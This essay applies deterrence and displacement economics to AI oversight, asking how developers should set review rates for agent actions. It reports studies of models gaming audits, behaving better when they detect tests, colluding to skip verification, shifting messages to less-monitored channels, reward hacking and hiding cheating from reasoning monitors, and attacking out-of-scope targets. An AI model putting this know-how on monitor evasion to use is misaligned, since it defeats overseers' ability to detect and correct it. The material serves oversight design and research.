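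*A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) shows when concentrating checks on one group reduces crime more than spreading them evenly. In its example, 50 of 100 citizens always obey the law, and the other 50 offend unless they are sure that the police will catch them. Police can check 50 people. If they choose at random, everyone has a 50% chance of being checked, so all 50 crime-prone citizens offend and the crime rate is one-half. If they check everyone with brown eyes and nobody with blue eyes, only the crime-prone citizens with blue eyes offend, and the rate falls to one-quarter. Eye colour is unrelated to crime in the example and serves only to concentrate the checks.

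Whether a crackdown helps depends on how offending changes as the chance of a check rises. Police should concentrate checks if the first few have little effect and later ones have much more, but keep the rate even if each additional check does less than the one before. In every case, police need no more than two rates of checking within a group of people who look alike to them.

A crackdown on one group works only if people know which group they are in, so police must publicise it. People must also be unable to switch groups. They can't easily change their eye colour, but an agent that can choose when to act might wait for an hour without checks.

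The theory fits a scheme in the Belgian province of Eastern Flanders. Police there announced which section of motorway would have radar checks during a given six-hour period, and hid the machine so that drivers couldn't slow down just for it. Eeckhout and colleagues used records from 2000 to 2003 covering 6.5 million cars and 206,146 tickets. They compared speeding in announced and unannounced periods, and estimate that slightly more enforcement would have saved lives worth about as much as it cost, so the police were already close to the right level.

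That difference also supplies the figure missing from Harcourt's argument. When two otherwise identical groups face different rates of checking,

responsiveness = (violation rate with few checks − violation rate with many) / (difference in checking rates)

In the eye-colour example, one additional check would let police add one more person to the group they always check, lowering the expected crime rate from 25% to 24.5%. A developer could similarly estimate the effect of additional reviews by announcing different review rates for two similar sets of tasks, then thoroughly reviewing a random sample from each set to count violations.

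### Weights when nobody knows the payoffs

The main objection to weighted odds is that setting them requires knowing what an agent gains from a violation, which no developer has measured. If the estimate is wrong, weighted checks can deter fewer violations than checks at an even rate. In the two-class example, suppose the gain from an ordinary violation is really 0.4. The threshold rises to 4.3%, so the weighted plan's rate of 3.7% deters none of the 900,000 ordinary violations, while an even rate of 5% would have deterred them all.

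Taylor and colleagues concede that models like ARMOR's can be quite sensitive to errors in the payoffs. But when they quadrupled the police's losses from successful attacks, the schedules for one and three checkpoints stayed the same and the schedule for two barely changed. Pita and colleagues found that varying the mix of two attacker types between 10% and 90% also made little difference. Neither test altered what each attacker stood to gain, which matters most for deterrence. In the two-target example, the 80% and 20% come entirely from the attacker's payoffs.

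In a robust version of the game, the developer replaces each exact payoff with a range and plans for the worst case in it. The weighted plan in the table already does this, since its rates of 16.3% and 3.7% deter both classes even if each gain is up to 75% higher than the developer's estimate. To cover gains up to three times the estimates, the developer would need rates of 25% and 6.25%, or about 8% of all actions instead of 3%.

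Experience can replace some of this information. Das and colleagues give a method for an agency that does not know how many applicants are tempted to lie and faces a different mix each round. The agency tries a limited set of audit plans and gradually favours those that do well. The upper limit on its average shortfall from the best fixed plan halves each time the number of rounds quadruples. But the agency still has to know the benefits and the penalties, which a developer does not know.

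How much more often a developer should review suspicious actions than ordinary ones therefore depends on what it can rule out. If an agent could gain as much from a violation that looks ordinary as from one that looks suspicious, the plan that best protects against the worst case reviews both classes at the same rate. To justify a lower rate for ordinary actions on deterrence grounds, the developer needs some reason to think they offer the agent less. This may be easier to establish than an exact payoff, since a web search that cannot reach private data plainly gives an agent less to take than a file transfer. Without such evidence, a minimum rate of random review, such as OpenAI's 5% of unflagged actions, limits the damage from a wrong guess.

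## How far AI agents respond to the chance of being checked

A developer who sets review rates has to guess how agents will respond to them. Economists have measured how people respond to the chance of being checked. The evidence on AI agents is newer and more limited, and it is easy to misread because checks can change an agent's behaviour in several ways.

### Three routes from checks to behaviour

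An agent may reason during a task about whether anyone is watching, and act accordingly. To do this, it needs some information about the checks, which could come from its instructions, its memory of earlier tasks, or what it learned in training about how developers work. Its behavior can change immediately, and can change back as soon as it concludes that nobody is watching.

Review can also change an agent's behavior through training, which is how the solver changed in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment. If reviewers' verdicts affect the reward, violations that reviewers miss keep their full reward and become more common. But raising the review rate for an agent already in use has no effect through training until the developer trains it again.

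The third route is through the developer, who finds a violation, works out the cause and changes the next version. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example. Staff trying out a model built for long tasks saw failures that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to build new tests, improved the model's alignment and added monitoring, then restored limited access.

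Deterrence theory describes the first route. Its arithmetic also works for training, because a penalty that outweighs the gain on average makes a violation less common. It doesn't describe the third route, where the developer learns from the check and the agent need not respond at all. What matters there is finding an example. If reviewers check a share r of a class of actions that contains n violations of the same kind, and recognise every violation they see, then

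chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

With 100 violations, a 5% review rate has a 99.4% chance of finding at least one, so a higher rate would barely increase that chance. With ten violations the chance is 40%, and with no reviews it is zero. A developer who relies on repairs therefore needs to review part of every class, but often only a small part.

The first two routes can also combine. Cam (2026) points out in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train* that GLM-5.3 and Claude Mythos 5.2 have both reasoned about how training affects behaviour. A model that did this reliably could behave well in training to avoid being changed, and training would then correct less than it appeared to. Cam suggests removing details of specific tests and oversight systems from training text, though so far the case for this rests mostly on argument.

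### What tax and policing studies found

The cleanest measurement of how people respond to the chance of being checked comes from a Danish experiment on more than 40,000 taxpayers, published by Henrik Kleven and colleagues in 2011. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the rest. The next year, it randomly assigned taxpayers to receive a letter announcing a certain audit, a letter announcing a 50% chance of one, or no letter.

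The first round of audits showed that people concealed roughly 40% of the income that only they reported, but almost none of the income that employers or banks also reported. People declared more of their self-reported income after an audit or a letter stating the chance of one, and the letter that said an audit was certain had the larger effect. Neither audits nor letters changed how much they declared of the income that employers or banks also reported. Because the authority assigned the letters at random, the experiment isolates the effect of a stated chance of an audit.

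The same people responded on one line of the tax form but not on another, where they had little room to cheat. Something similar may be true of agents. Software records an agent's commands whether or not the agent mentions them, but often only the agent can say why it changed a file. Checks might change those explanations more than they change the behavior that is already logged.

Paul Heaton's 2010 study of New Jersey is closer to Harcourt's subject. After a scandal over racial profiling by the state police in the late 1990s, the state introduced reforms, and police arrested fewer minority suspects for car theft. Car thefts then rose in areas with larger Black populations, which suggests that offenders responded to the weaker enforcement. Part of the rise could also have come from thieves whom police would otherwise have arrested. The study is evidence against the idea that profiled groups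 ignore policing, but Harcourt's argument also depends on how everyone else responds, which the rise in thefts does not show.

People in both places had months to notice a change and could remember what happened to them last time. Many AI agents start each task with no memory of the previous one.

### When an agent's own report decides what reviewers check

An agent whose reasoning describes a risky step as routine may get a lower suspicion score. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a simple version of this problem.

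In their set-up, a model answers a question and then rates, from 0 to 1, how much each factor in the question influenced its answer. In a question about which of two people is likelier to be hired, the factors might include race and punctuality. A verifier audits a factor by changing it three times and counting how often the answer changes. The model loses the square of the difference between its rating and the result. Auditing every factor is too expensive, so the verifier needs a rule for choosing:

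- Under proportional auditing, a factor's chance of an audit rises with the model's rating of it.
- Under top-k auditing, the verifier audits a set number of factors, starting with the highest ratings.
- Under report-independent auditing, every factor has a fixed chance of an audit whatever the model reports.
- A mixed rule reserves part of the budget, such as 10%, for audits that ignore the ratings.

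Suppose a factor changes the answer half the time. An honest rating of 0.5 still incurs a small loss when the verifier audits it, because three trials can't come out at exactly one-half. The average loss is 0.5 × 0.5 / 3, or about 0.083. A rating of zero would incur an average loss of 0.333 in an audit, but under proportional auditing the verifier never audits a factor rated zero, so the false rating incurs no loss. If the chance of an audit is fixed, the honest rating's average loss is 0.25 lower per audit.

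Zhang and colleagues first simulated an agent that always picks the report with the best expected score, using 4,000 cases drawn from real models' answers. Under proportional auditing, the agent reported 36.9% of all factors as having no influence when they had some. The other 63.1% seem to be factors that truly had none, because the agent inflated exactly that share when a bonus rewarded it for naming factors. If so, the agent hid every influential factor under proportional auditing. Some of this may reflect how the simulation broke ties. A factor that always changes the answer creates no noise, so by the paper's formula an honest report of it carries no penalty either.

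Auditing the simulated agent at a rate that did not depend on its reports made all of its ratings truthful, and a 10% floor on the chance of an audit made about 98% truthful. How high the floor should be depends on the quality of the audits. If every factor changed the answer half the time, the paper's formula would require a floor above 25% before complete honesty beat complete silence. With ten trials per audit instead of three, about 9% would be enough.

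Five commercial models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families then faced the same choice on questions about social bias, arithmetic, reading and common sense. When the prompt listed the expected reward for each report, the models almost always chose to suppress under proportional auditing and to report truthfully under report-independent auditing. This is weak evidence that they tend to game audits, because the prompt also included an instruction to pick the option with the highest number. They adapted much less when they had only a description of the audit rule and had to work out the best report themselves.

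In repeated rounds with feedback, proportional auditing pushed the models towards hiding more, most clearly for the two strongest models in a 20-round game. Zhang and colleagues treat this as evidence only of the effect's direction. Today's models seem able to follow an audit incentive when someone spells it out, but they don't reliably find it on their own.

### Penalties after a habit has formed

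*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested what happens when penalties are introduced after agents are already used to breaking a rule. Two agents checked each other's work on computer code. An agent was allowed to accept its partner's work only after seeing the complete log, but the logs were always too large for the channel between them, so the only permitted verdict was to reject. However, the agents had an incentive to accept, because each verdict that matched the true quality of the work earned 10 points and the work was usually good.

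Cahyono used 15 pairs of agents for each of three models. Once both agents in a pair had broken the rule together twice, Cahyono saved their history and restarted from it under different conditions. The table gives the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted without the log.

| Condition after the habit formed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
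| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, with a notice | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Penalty, no explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, both memories deleted | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The unexplained penalty had no reliable effect on any model. GPT-6-Luna's violation rate appeared to fall, but it did so in only six of its 15 pairs. When a message naming the violation was added, GPT-6-Luna's rate fell in all 15 pairs, while the other two models mostly continued the violation. Both penalties deducted the same number of points, so the explanation must account for the change in GPT-6-Luna's response.

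This was not a strong test of deterrence, though. The 10-point penalty seems only to cancel what an agent earned by correctly accepting good work. It also applied to every unverified acceptance, so the experiment didn't test how agents would respond to a 5% or 20% chance of a penalty.

In the experiment, agents with no record of earlier violations in memory went back to rejecting once the reward for violations stopped, while those with a record often kept committing them. If agents keep long memories, a developer who starts checking late may have to clear those memories as well as raise the review rate.

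Of the changes that left memories intact, fixing the channel worked best. Once complete logs could get through, agents with the habit accepted deliberately faulty work in only two of 135 cases. These agents had been breaking a rule that kept them from their reward, a violation that seemed likely to be hard to deter, and removing the obstacle worked better than punishing them.

A clearer rule can have a similar effect. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes simulated hacking exercises by the UK AI Security Institute in which the model attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access. With no change in checking, it did so in two of 500 runs when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly.

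### Behaviour in tests and behaviour in use

Most of the evidence on whether models respond to observation comes from safety tests, because models often recognise that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. When Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra, the model's reasoning mentioned a possible test in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort, and in 50.6% at maximum effort. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against the model being aligned.

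Anthropic looks at a model's internal activity as well as its words. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company judged that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how the choices changed, or by how much.

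In two earlier experiments, models behaved better when they thought they were being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes one in which researchers edited models' reasoning. Covert misbehaviour rose when they deleted thoughts about being in a test and fell when they inserted such thoughts. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a similar result from Anthropic, which suppressed one of a Claude model's internal signals of being in a test and saw a moderate rise in misaligned behaviour.

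*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Anthropic's models in an environment with a tempting shortcut. Adding one sentence that said the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%. The same sentence cut the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative, but the difference between the two models is large.

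OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared tests with similar situations in real use, where an agent meets a warning or restriction during a long task and has to decide what to do. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved its success rate in opposite directions. The gaps were largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrong.

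These findings may be compatible, because peralice's sentence also revealed part of the purpose by saying that the benchmark measured behaviour. A model told that its conduct is being examined has a reason to avoid the shortcut, while one that treats the exercise as a test of skill may ignore a warning to finish the task.

A model that recognises a test may conclude that someone is watching. It may also conclude that nothing real is at stake, which could make it careless. Only the first belief concerns the chance of being checked. None of these experiments separates the effects of the two beliefs, so they can't provide the responsiveness figure that a developer needs.

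Models' awareness of tests also makes it harder to tell which route produced an improvement. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test that tempts a model to attack systems outside its task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 55.4% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI says it didn't train Astra on copies of this test but did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions elsewhere, so the improvement could have come from the developer's route. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* objects that Astra reasoned about how it would be graded in at least half of the runs. OpenAI interprets this reasoning as largely about whether the task was deliberately impossible.

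A comparison based on ordinary work is more reassuring. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its staff's past coding tasks with both models. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. But when OpenAI excluded every task where either model had shown such awareness, Astra still received 57% fewer flags than Sol. Awareness expressed in the reasoning therefore doesn't explain the improvement, though unstated awareness still might.

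Fewer flags can also mean that an agent is hiding its misbehavior better. In one of OpenAI's evaluations, Astra occasionally evaded a monitor after learning only that the monitor was reading its reasoning. An agent that reacts this way responds to checks by evading them, whereas deterrence requires it to misbehave less.

### What low, high and uneven responsiveness would favour

peralice's figures give a rough sense of scale. Suppose that the added sentence had the same effect as moving from no review to certain review, and that partial review has a proportional effect. A fall from 34% to 7% then corresponds to a responsiveness of about 0.8, so reviewing 5% of actions would cut violations by 4%. For Fable 5.1 the responsiveness would be 0.07 and the cut about a third of 1%. A responsiveness above 1 requires an agent that stops well before review is certain, as the agent in the inspection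 game does at 10%.

In this version of the two-class example from the discussion of Harcourt, both classes respond equally to the chance of review. The developer still has 50,000 reviews for the same million actions, and the weighted plan reviews 10% of suspicious actions and 4.4% of ordinary ones. The table shows total violations.

| Responsiveness of both classes | All reviews on the suspicious class | Same review rate for both | Weighted |
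|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,500 | 6,500 | 6,500 |
| 1 | 5,500 | 6,175 | 6,100 |
| 10 | 4,500 | 3,250 | 2,500 |
| 20 | 4,500 | 0 | 500 |

If agents don't respond at all, the plans differ only in how many violations they catch: 1,000 for targeting, 400 for the weighted plan and 325 for an even rate. At a responsiveness of 1, targeting also prevents the most. High responsiveness reverses the order, even though both classes are equally hard to deter, because full targeting uses reviews on suspicious actions that are already deterred. In this example, an even rate overtakes full targeting at a responsiveness of about 6.

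If agents respond to the chance of being checked more for some actions than for others, the plan that puts more reviews on those actions benefits. Random checking benefits only if they are the ordinary actions. The AI studies show large differences between models, such as the 19% and 86% after Cahyono's audit message, but they don't compare suspicious and ordinary actions by the same agent, so Harcourt's premise is still untested for AI. A weighted plan limits the loss if a guess about which actions respond more is wrong in either direction, but it catches less today.

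It seems safer to assume that agents now in use respond little to the review rate. They seldom know the rate, they adapt weakly when they have to work out the incentive themselves, and they usually face little consequence when a violation is caught. That favours concentrating reviews where the suspicion scores are highest. A developer still needs to review a small random share of everything else, because it can't repair faults that nobody has seen.

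The assumption may not hold for long. Fable 5.2 behaved differently only about four days after peralice wrote about earlier models failing to stop cheating in obvious tests. A developer would therefore need to measure responsiveness again for each new model.

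## Whether misconduct moves to what is not checked

In the worked example of Harcourt's argument, the violation rate in each class of action depends only on that class's chance of review. But an offender who can break a rule in several ways may switch to one that nobody checks, which criminologists call displacement. If agents did this often, a developer who reviewed the most suspicious actions could see violations fall among those actions while the total stayed the same.

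Offending can move to another place, as when a burglar changes streets, or to another time, as when a driver waits until the checkpoint closes. It can also change form, so an agent might commit the same violation in a way that looks like ordinary work. But checks can also reduce offending in places they don't cover, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits. Patrols on one street, for example, sometimes reduce crime on the next, perhaps because offenders don't know where the patrol ends.

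The size of the problem is a simple ratio:

displacement share = rise in violations elsewhere / fall in violations where checks increased

In Harcourt's example, assigning every review to the suspicious class cut its violations from 2,000 to 1,000. If 40% of the deterred violations reappeared among ordinary actions, the net reduction would be 600. If all of them reappeared, the reviews would prevent nothing. The share that reappears is negative when violations among ordinary actions also fall, an effect called diffusion of benefits.

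The numerator is hard to observe because it consists of violations among unchecked actions. If reviewers find fewer violations, agents could be behaving better or their misconduct could have moved to actions that aren't checked. A developer therefore needs a measure of misconduct that doesn't come from the monitor and that covers unchecked actions too.

### Drink-driving checkpoints in Rajasthan

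Accident records provided such a measure in the Indian state of Rajasthan, where police let researchers randomise a crackdown on drink-driving across 223 police stations in 2010 and 2011 (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024, *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*). Before the random assignment, police chiefs ranked the three best spots in each area for catching drunk drivers. Some stations then held all their checkpoints at the best spot, on the best day of the week. Others rotated among the three spots on random days, and a comparison group ran no crackdown.

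The researchers counted night-time accidents and deaths across each station's whole area, including roads that never had a checkpoint, so the figures would still include a drunk driver who avoided the police and then crashed. The records don't include whether alcohol was involved in each accident, which makes the measure noisy, but officers couldn't change it just by choosing where to look.

| Compared with no crackdown | Fixed checkpoint | Rotating checkpoints |
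|---|---|---|
| Accidents at night | No significant change | 35% lower |
| Deaths at night | No significant change | 36% lower |
| Drunk drivers at a final check on the second-best road | 32% lower | 63% lower |

At the fixed checkpoints, officers caught fewer drunk drivers per night when they held checks more often. Accidents did not fall significantly, so many of the missing drivers had probably taken another road, though a police chief might well have mistaken the lower numbers caught for deterrence. At the rotating checkpoints, more frequent checks did not reduce the number caught.

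An earlier version of the paper, by Duflo, Banerjee and Keniston (2019), makes this comparison more precise. It looks only at the best road, and only at stations that checked that road about once a week. Some stations used it as their single fixed checkpoint, while others rotated checks among it and two other roads. As checks accumulated, the catch fell at the fixed checkpoints but not at the rotating ones. Officers checked the best road equally often in both groups, so the most likely explanation is that drivers had an unchecked alternative only where the checkpoint was fixed.

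Not all the drivers moved. In the week after the crackdown, police held one last checkpoint at the second-best spot in 109 areas. Officers at the fixed-checkpoint stations had never checked that road before, yet they found 32% fewer drunk drivers there than officers in the comparison group. Drivers who met the police on one road seem to have concluded that others were risky too. The 2019 version estimates, from a model of drivers' choices, that the displaced drink-driving went to the third and least popular road. If so, the same checkpoint reduced drink-driving on one unchecked road and increased it on another, and a study that measured only one of those roads would have reached the wrong conclusion.

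Some driving may also have moved to the daytime, when accidents rose in the rotating areas during the crackdown, though the rise could be chance. The main result is fairly secure for accidents but less so for deaths, where the difference between fixed and rotating checkpoints isn't statistically significant. The exact sizes of the falls in the rotating areas depend on the analysis, and were 29% and 30% in the 2019 version.

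How long a fixed checkpoint stays useful depends on how fast drivers learn to avoid it. Where police held one check a week, they caught more drunk drivers at the fixed spot than at the rotating ones during the first two weeks, as expected from targeting, but the fixed spot had no advantage even in that period where they held two or three checks a week.

Banerjee and colleagues fitted a model in which drivers learn about the crackdown by trying different roads, and used it to simulate other plans. Given what Rajasthan's drivers believed at the start, police would have done best with a campaign of about 100 days, long enough to convince them that officers were checking every road. If drivers had begun with an accurate idea of how police run crackdowns, the best campaign would have lasted 20 days, with 90% of checkpoints on the favourite road, mainly to show that a crackdown had started. So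 the case for spreading checks out depends on what offenders believe as well as how easily they can move.

### Illegal fish in Chile

Chile bans the sale of Pacific hake every September, when the fish reproduce. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022), in *Slippery Fish*, randomised inspections across 106 circuits, which are groups of vendors who move together between street markets on different days. Inspectors visited 83 of them, 39 on a regular timetable and 44 on unpredictable days. Vendors selling hake risked losing the fish and paying a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings.

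The independent measure came from mystery shoppers, who made about 900 visits. They asked for hake even when none was on display, and they didn't know which markets had inspections. They found that some vendors had adapted by hiding the hake, and others by selling it on ice as fish frozen before the ban, which inspectors tended to tolerate.

Inspections cut the chance that a stall was openly selling fresh hake by 17.8 percentage points, which is the figure an official would have reported after counting only the fish on display. They cut the chance that a stall was selling hake in any form by only 13.0 points, and that estimate is also consistent with no effect.

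The researchers also tested a publicity campaign that asked shoppers not to buy hake during the ban. It reduced open sales by 13.3 points and total sales by almost as much, 13.1 points. That makes sense, because vendors gain little by hiding fish that fewer people want. The figures are too imprecise to prove it, but they suggest that reducing the reward for an offence causes less displacement than raising the chance of getting caught.

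Predictability made a clearer difference. Unpredictable visits reduced total sales by 19.2 points and predictable ones by 6.0, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.036). Vendors who knew the timetable could shift their sales to other days and markets.

Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak also report that less frequent inspections worked better, producing a fall of 16.2 points against 7.0 for frequent ones. They argue that vendors learn more about what inspectors overlook with each visit. This is plausible, but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.28), and in their own model frequent inspection works better in the long run. The result doesn't justify a developer cutting its review rate.

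### Patrols on the worst streets

Studies of hot-spot policing, which concentrates patrols on the few streets with the most crime, are more encouraging about targeting. In a Minneapolis experiment that Lawrence Sherman and David Weisburd published in 1995, hot spots that got about twice the usual patrols had 25% to 50% less disorder. Several studies have checked whether crime moved nearby. Banerjee and colleagues report that some found little displacement and others found that crime also fell in the surrounding area. Jabri's study of software-directed patrols likewise found no sign that crime had moved to neighbouring areas.

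Bogotá is a partial exception. In a study published in 2021, Christopher Blattman and colleagues increased police patrols on randomly chosen streets there. According to Banerjee and colleagues, property crime seems to have moved to other streets, while violent crime mostly did not. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak describe the same research more pessimistically, as showing that intensive policing moves crime to nearby streets and leaves total violent crime unchanged. Property crime may be easier to move because a thief can steal on many streets, while a fight usually depends on who happens to be there.

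Researchers can also miss displacement that is spread thinly. Suppose every street normally has ten crimes a year, and patrols reduce crime by two a year on each of 100 streets, but all 200 crimes move to the 1,000 streets around them. Total crime is unchanged, but it falls by 20% on the patrolled streets and rises by only 2% on the others. Researchers would easily detect the fall but could miss the rise, and wrongly conclude that the patrols had prevented crime.

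It is unclear how well this carries over to AI agents. A burglar who moves across town has to learn a new area, whereas an agent can often do the same thing with a different command, which would make displacement easier. But an agent has to know what gets reviewed before it can avoid review, and most agents now in use have little information about that.

### Two routes and one monitor

The most direct AI test of displacement so far used two simple learning programs, not language models. In Liu and Xia's *Monitoring One Channel Is Not Communication Control* (2026), a sender saw which of four answers was correct and could pass one of eight symbols to a receiver, which then guessed. Both programs earned a point for a correct guess, and they had to develop their own code.

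The sender could use a public route, which deducted no points and delivered 98% of messages, or a shadow route, which deducted 0.08 points and delivered 84%. Liu and Xia ran 2,000 rounds of training without a monitor, then began penalising messages that a monitor had inspected and understood. In one version, the monitor inspected up to 95% of public messages but no more than 15% of shadow ones.

Liu and Xia compare the routes with a formula much like the one in the inspection game:

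value of a route = value of the messages it delivers − cost of using it − penalty × share inspected × chance that an inspection leads to a penalty

The table applies the formula, assuming for simplicity that a delivered message is worth 1 and that every inspection leads to a penalty. The penalty values are invented.

| Monitoring | Public route | Shadow route | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.76 | Public |
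| 95% of public, 15% of shadow, penalty 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.69 | Shadow |
| 95% of both, penalty 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.29 | Public |
| 95% of both, penalty 1.1 | −0.07 | −0.29 | Send nothing |

Monitoring both routes removes the reason to switch, but the messages stop only when the penalty outweighs their value. Raising the penalty without widening coverage doesn't help, because with uneven monitoring and a penalty of 1.1, the shadow route would still be worth about 0.6.

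The experiment went much as the formula predicts. Without a monitor, the programs sent about 14% of messages by the shadow route. Uneven monitoring raised that share to 84% in the first set of 20 runs and 71% in a second set, while the receiver still guessed correctly about 91% of the time. When the monitor covered both routes, the shadow share fell to about 27%. The programs still communicated, mostly by the public route, and the receiver guessed correctly more than 98% of the time.

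Someone who watched only the public route under uneven monitoring would have seen traffic collapse and might have concluded that the programs had stopped talking. Liu and Xia used several tests to rule this out:

- They confirmed that a working code had formed before monitoring began, which it had in 39 of 40 runs. Otherwise silence could mean that the programs had never learned to communicate.
- They started every version of a run from the same trained programs, so that later differences came from the monitoring.
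- They froze the programs after training and shuffled the messages. Accuracy fell by nearly 60 percentage points, so the receiver was still relying on them.
- They compared uneven coverage with full coverage. Most of the movement disappeared when both routes carried the same risk, which points to the gap in coverage as its cause.

In another version, Liu and Xia penalised correct guesses instead of messages. Accuracy fell to between 14% and 19%, below the 25% expected from blind guessing. The penalty had made wrong answers more rewarding than right ones, so the score alone would wrongly suggest that communication had stopped.

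A separate test gave the sender an explicit option to stay silent and a penalty that favoured silence. The sender stopped sending altogether in 18 of 20 runs, but some communication continued in the other two. So communication can be suppressed, though the suppression wasn't complete even in a game this small.

Liu and Xia built the shadow route into the game, so their experiment shows that learning programs will use a less-monitored route they already have, but not that they will discover one. The programs also adapted through training, so the result doesn't apply directly to AI agents already in use.

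### Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning

Misconduct can also move within a single task, between what a model writes in its reasoning and what it does. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI demonstrated this in 2025 in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They first showed how much reading the reasoning helps a monitor. On two common kinds of cheating during the training of an advanced model, a monitor that saw both reasoning and actions caught 95% of cases, while one that saw only actions and outputs caught 60%.

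The researchers next tested what would happen if training penalised the suspicious reasoning. They gave a less advanced model programming tasks in which some software tests were failing, rewarded it for making the tests pass, and told it not to edit them. They could detect cheating without a monitor by undoing the model's changes to the tests and checking whether its program still passed.

One copy of the model earned reward for passing the tests alone. It learned to cheat often and wrote openly about doing so, and by the middle of training the monitor caught nearly every case. A second copy earned the reward only if it also avoided triggering the monitor. It cheated less and solved more problems honestly, but it still cheated at a substantial rate, and the monitor caught almost none of it.

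Early in training, the penalty led to more honest solutions and no more cheating than before, but problems appeared later. Baker and colleagues could identify the right time to stop only because they had the independent test, and no such test is available for most real tasks.

By the ratio above, displacement here was partial. The penalty reduced total cheating, but nearly all the cheating that remained had become invisible to the monitor. The fixed checkpoints in Rajasthan did not clearly reduce total misconduct.

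### How hard to penalise, and what a low reading means

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied which penalties have this effect. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on programming tasks with a similar loophole and repeated each set-up ten times. When a standard probe or AI judge supplied the penalty, most runs still ended in cheating. Heavier or more frequent penalties suppressed cheating better, but they also led the model to evade the monitor more often. Evasion appeared even in some runs where cheating never took hold.

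A monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it worked. The researchers built artificial monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time and made their mistakes at random. These did at least as well as real monitors of the same or higher accuracy. A model can learn to exploit mistakes that a monitor makes consistently, but not random ones, because they have no pattern. With the 90% version, cheating earned about 0.8 points on average and an honest attempt about 1.25, so training favoured honest attempts.

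The model in this study wrote no reasoning, and the monitors checked its answers or its internal activity. So leaving a model's reasoning unpenalised doesn't fully solve the problem. Training against any monitor that consistently misses certain kinds of misconduct can push the model towards those kinds. Wong and colleagues also found that adding easier problems reduced cheating with or without a monitor. Like the publicity campaign in Chile, adding easier problems reduces what the offender stands to gain.

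Low suspicion scores do not prove that training against a monitor has worked, as Zhou and Tao (2026) show in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on programming problems that each had one visible test and several hidden ones. They counted a program as cheating if it passed the visible test but failed a hidden one. Before training, each of the three monitors rated a cheating answer as more suspicious than an honest one about three times in four.

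Two of the monitors scored how early the model settled on its final answer. The median score at the end of training was zero in all six runs that used them, but the share of cheating answers was between 9% and 16% in three runs and between 88% and 94% in the other three. For one of these monitors, the run with the most cheating had the lowest average score. The third monitor also gave scores near zero, while the model cheated in more than 95% of its answers. That monitor took its readings at a different point from the one where the researchers had validated it, so it barely worked from the start.

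The study used three runs per monitor on one small model, which is too little data to estimate how often this happens. But one clear case is enough to show that a low score alone is not proof of good behaviour. Zhou and Tao call for a separate check on behaviour, such as their hidden tests. Reviewers who check a random sample of low-scoring actions may miss the same violations as the monitor if they rely on the same evidence. The sample measures displacement only if they use different evidence, such as the results of rerunning the agent's work.

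### Keeping verdicts out of training

Baker and colleagues recommend against putting strong training pressure on a model's reasoning, so that the reasoning stays useful for monitoring. The developer would use the monitor's verdicts to watch the model but not to set its rewards. The developer may then have to accept a model that performs slightly worse or costs more to run, which Baker and colleagues call a monitorability tax.

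Safety also suffers, because a developer may have hundreds of examples of a model breaking a rule but be unable to use them in the most direct way, by penalising the behaviour until it stops. The invented figures below illustrate how much this could matter.

| Per 1,000 tasks | Verdicts kept out of training | Verdicts used as penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 100 | 40 |
| Violations caught | 95 | 2 |
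| Violations missed | 5 | 38 |

If catching a violation prevents all its harm, the first model is much safer, with five harmful violations instead of 38. If nobody acts on what the monitor catches, the second is safer, with 40 instead of 100. The two are equally safe when catching a violation prevents about 65% of its harm. The policy therefore makes much more sense for a developer that can stop a job quickly than for one that reads its alerts a week later.

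The developer can still use flagged cases to repair training tasks, as OpenAI's researchers did when they found and fixed loopholes that had rewarded cheating. Baker and colleagues warn that even this could slowly shift misconduct to loopholes the monitor never flags, because those stay open and exploiting them is still rewarded. They had found no evidence of such a shift. A developer could reduce the risk by also thoroughly checking a random sample of work and repairing the loopholes found there.

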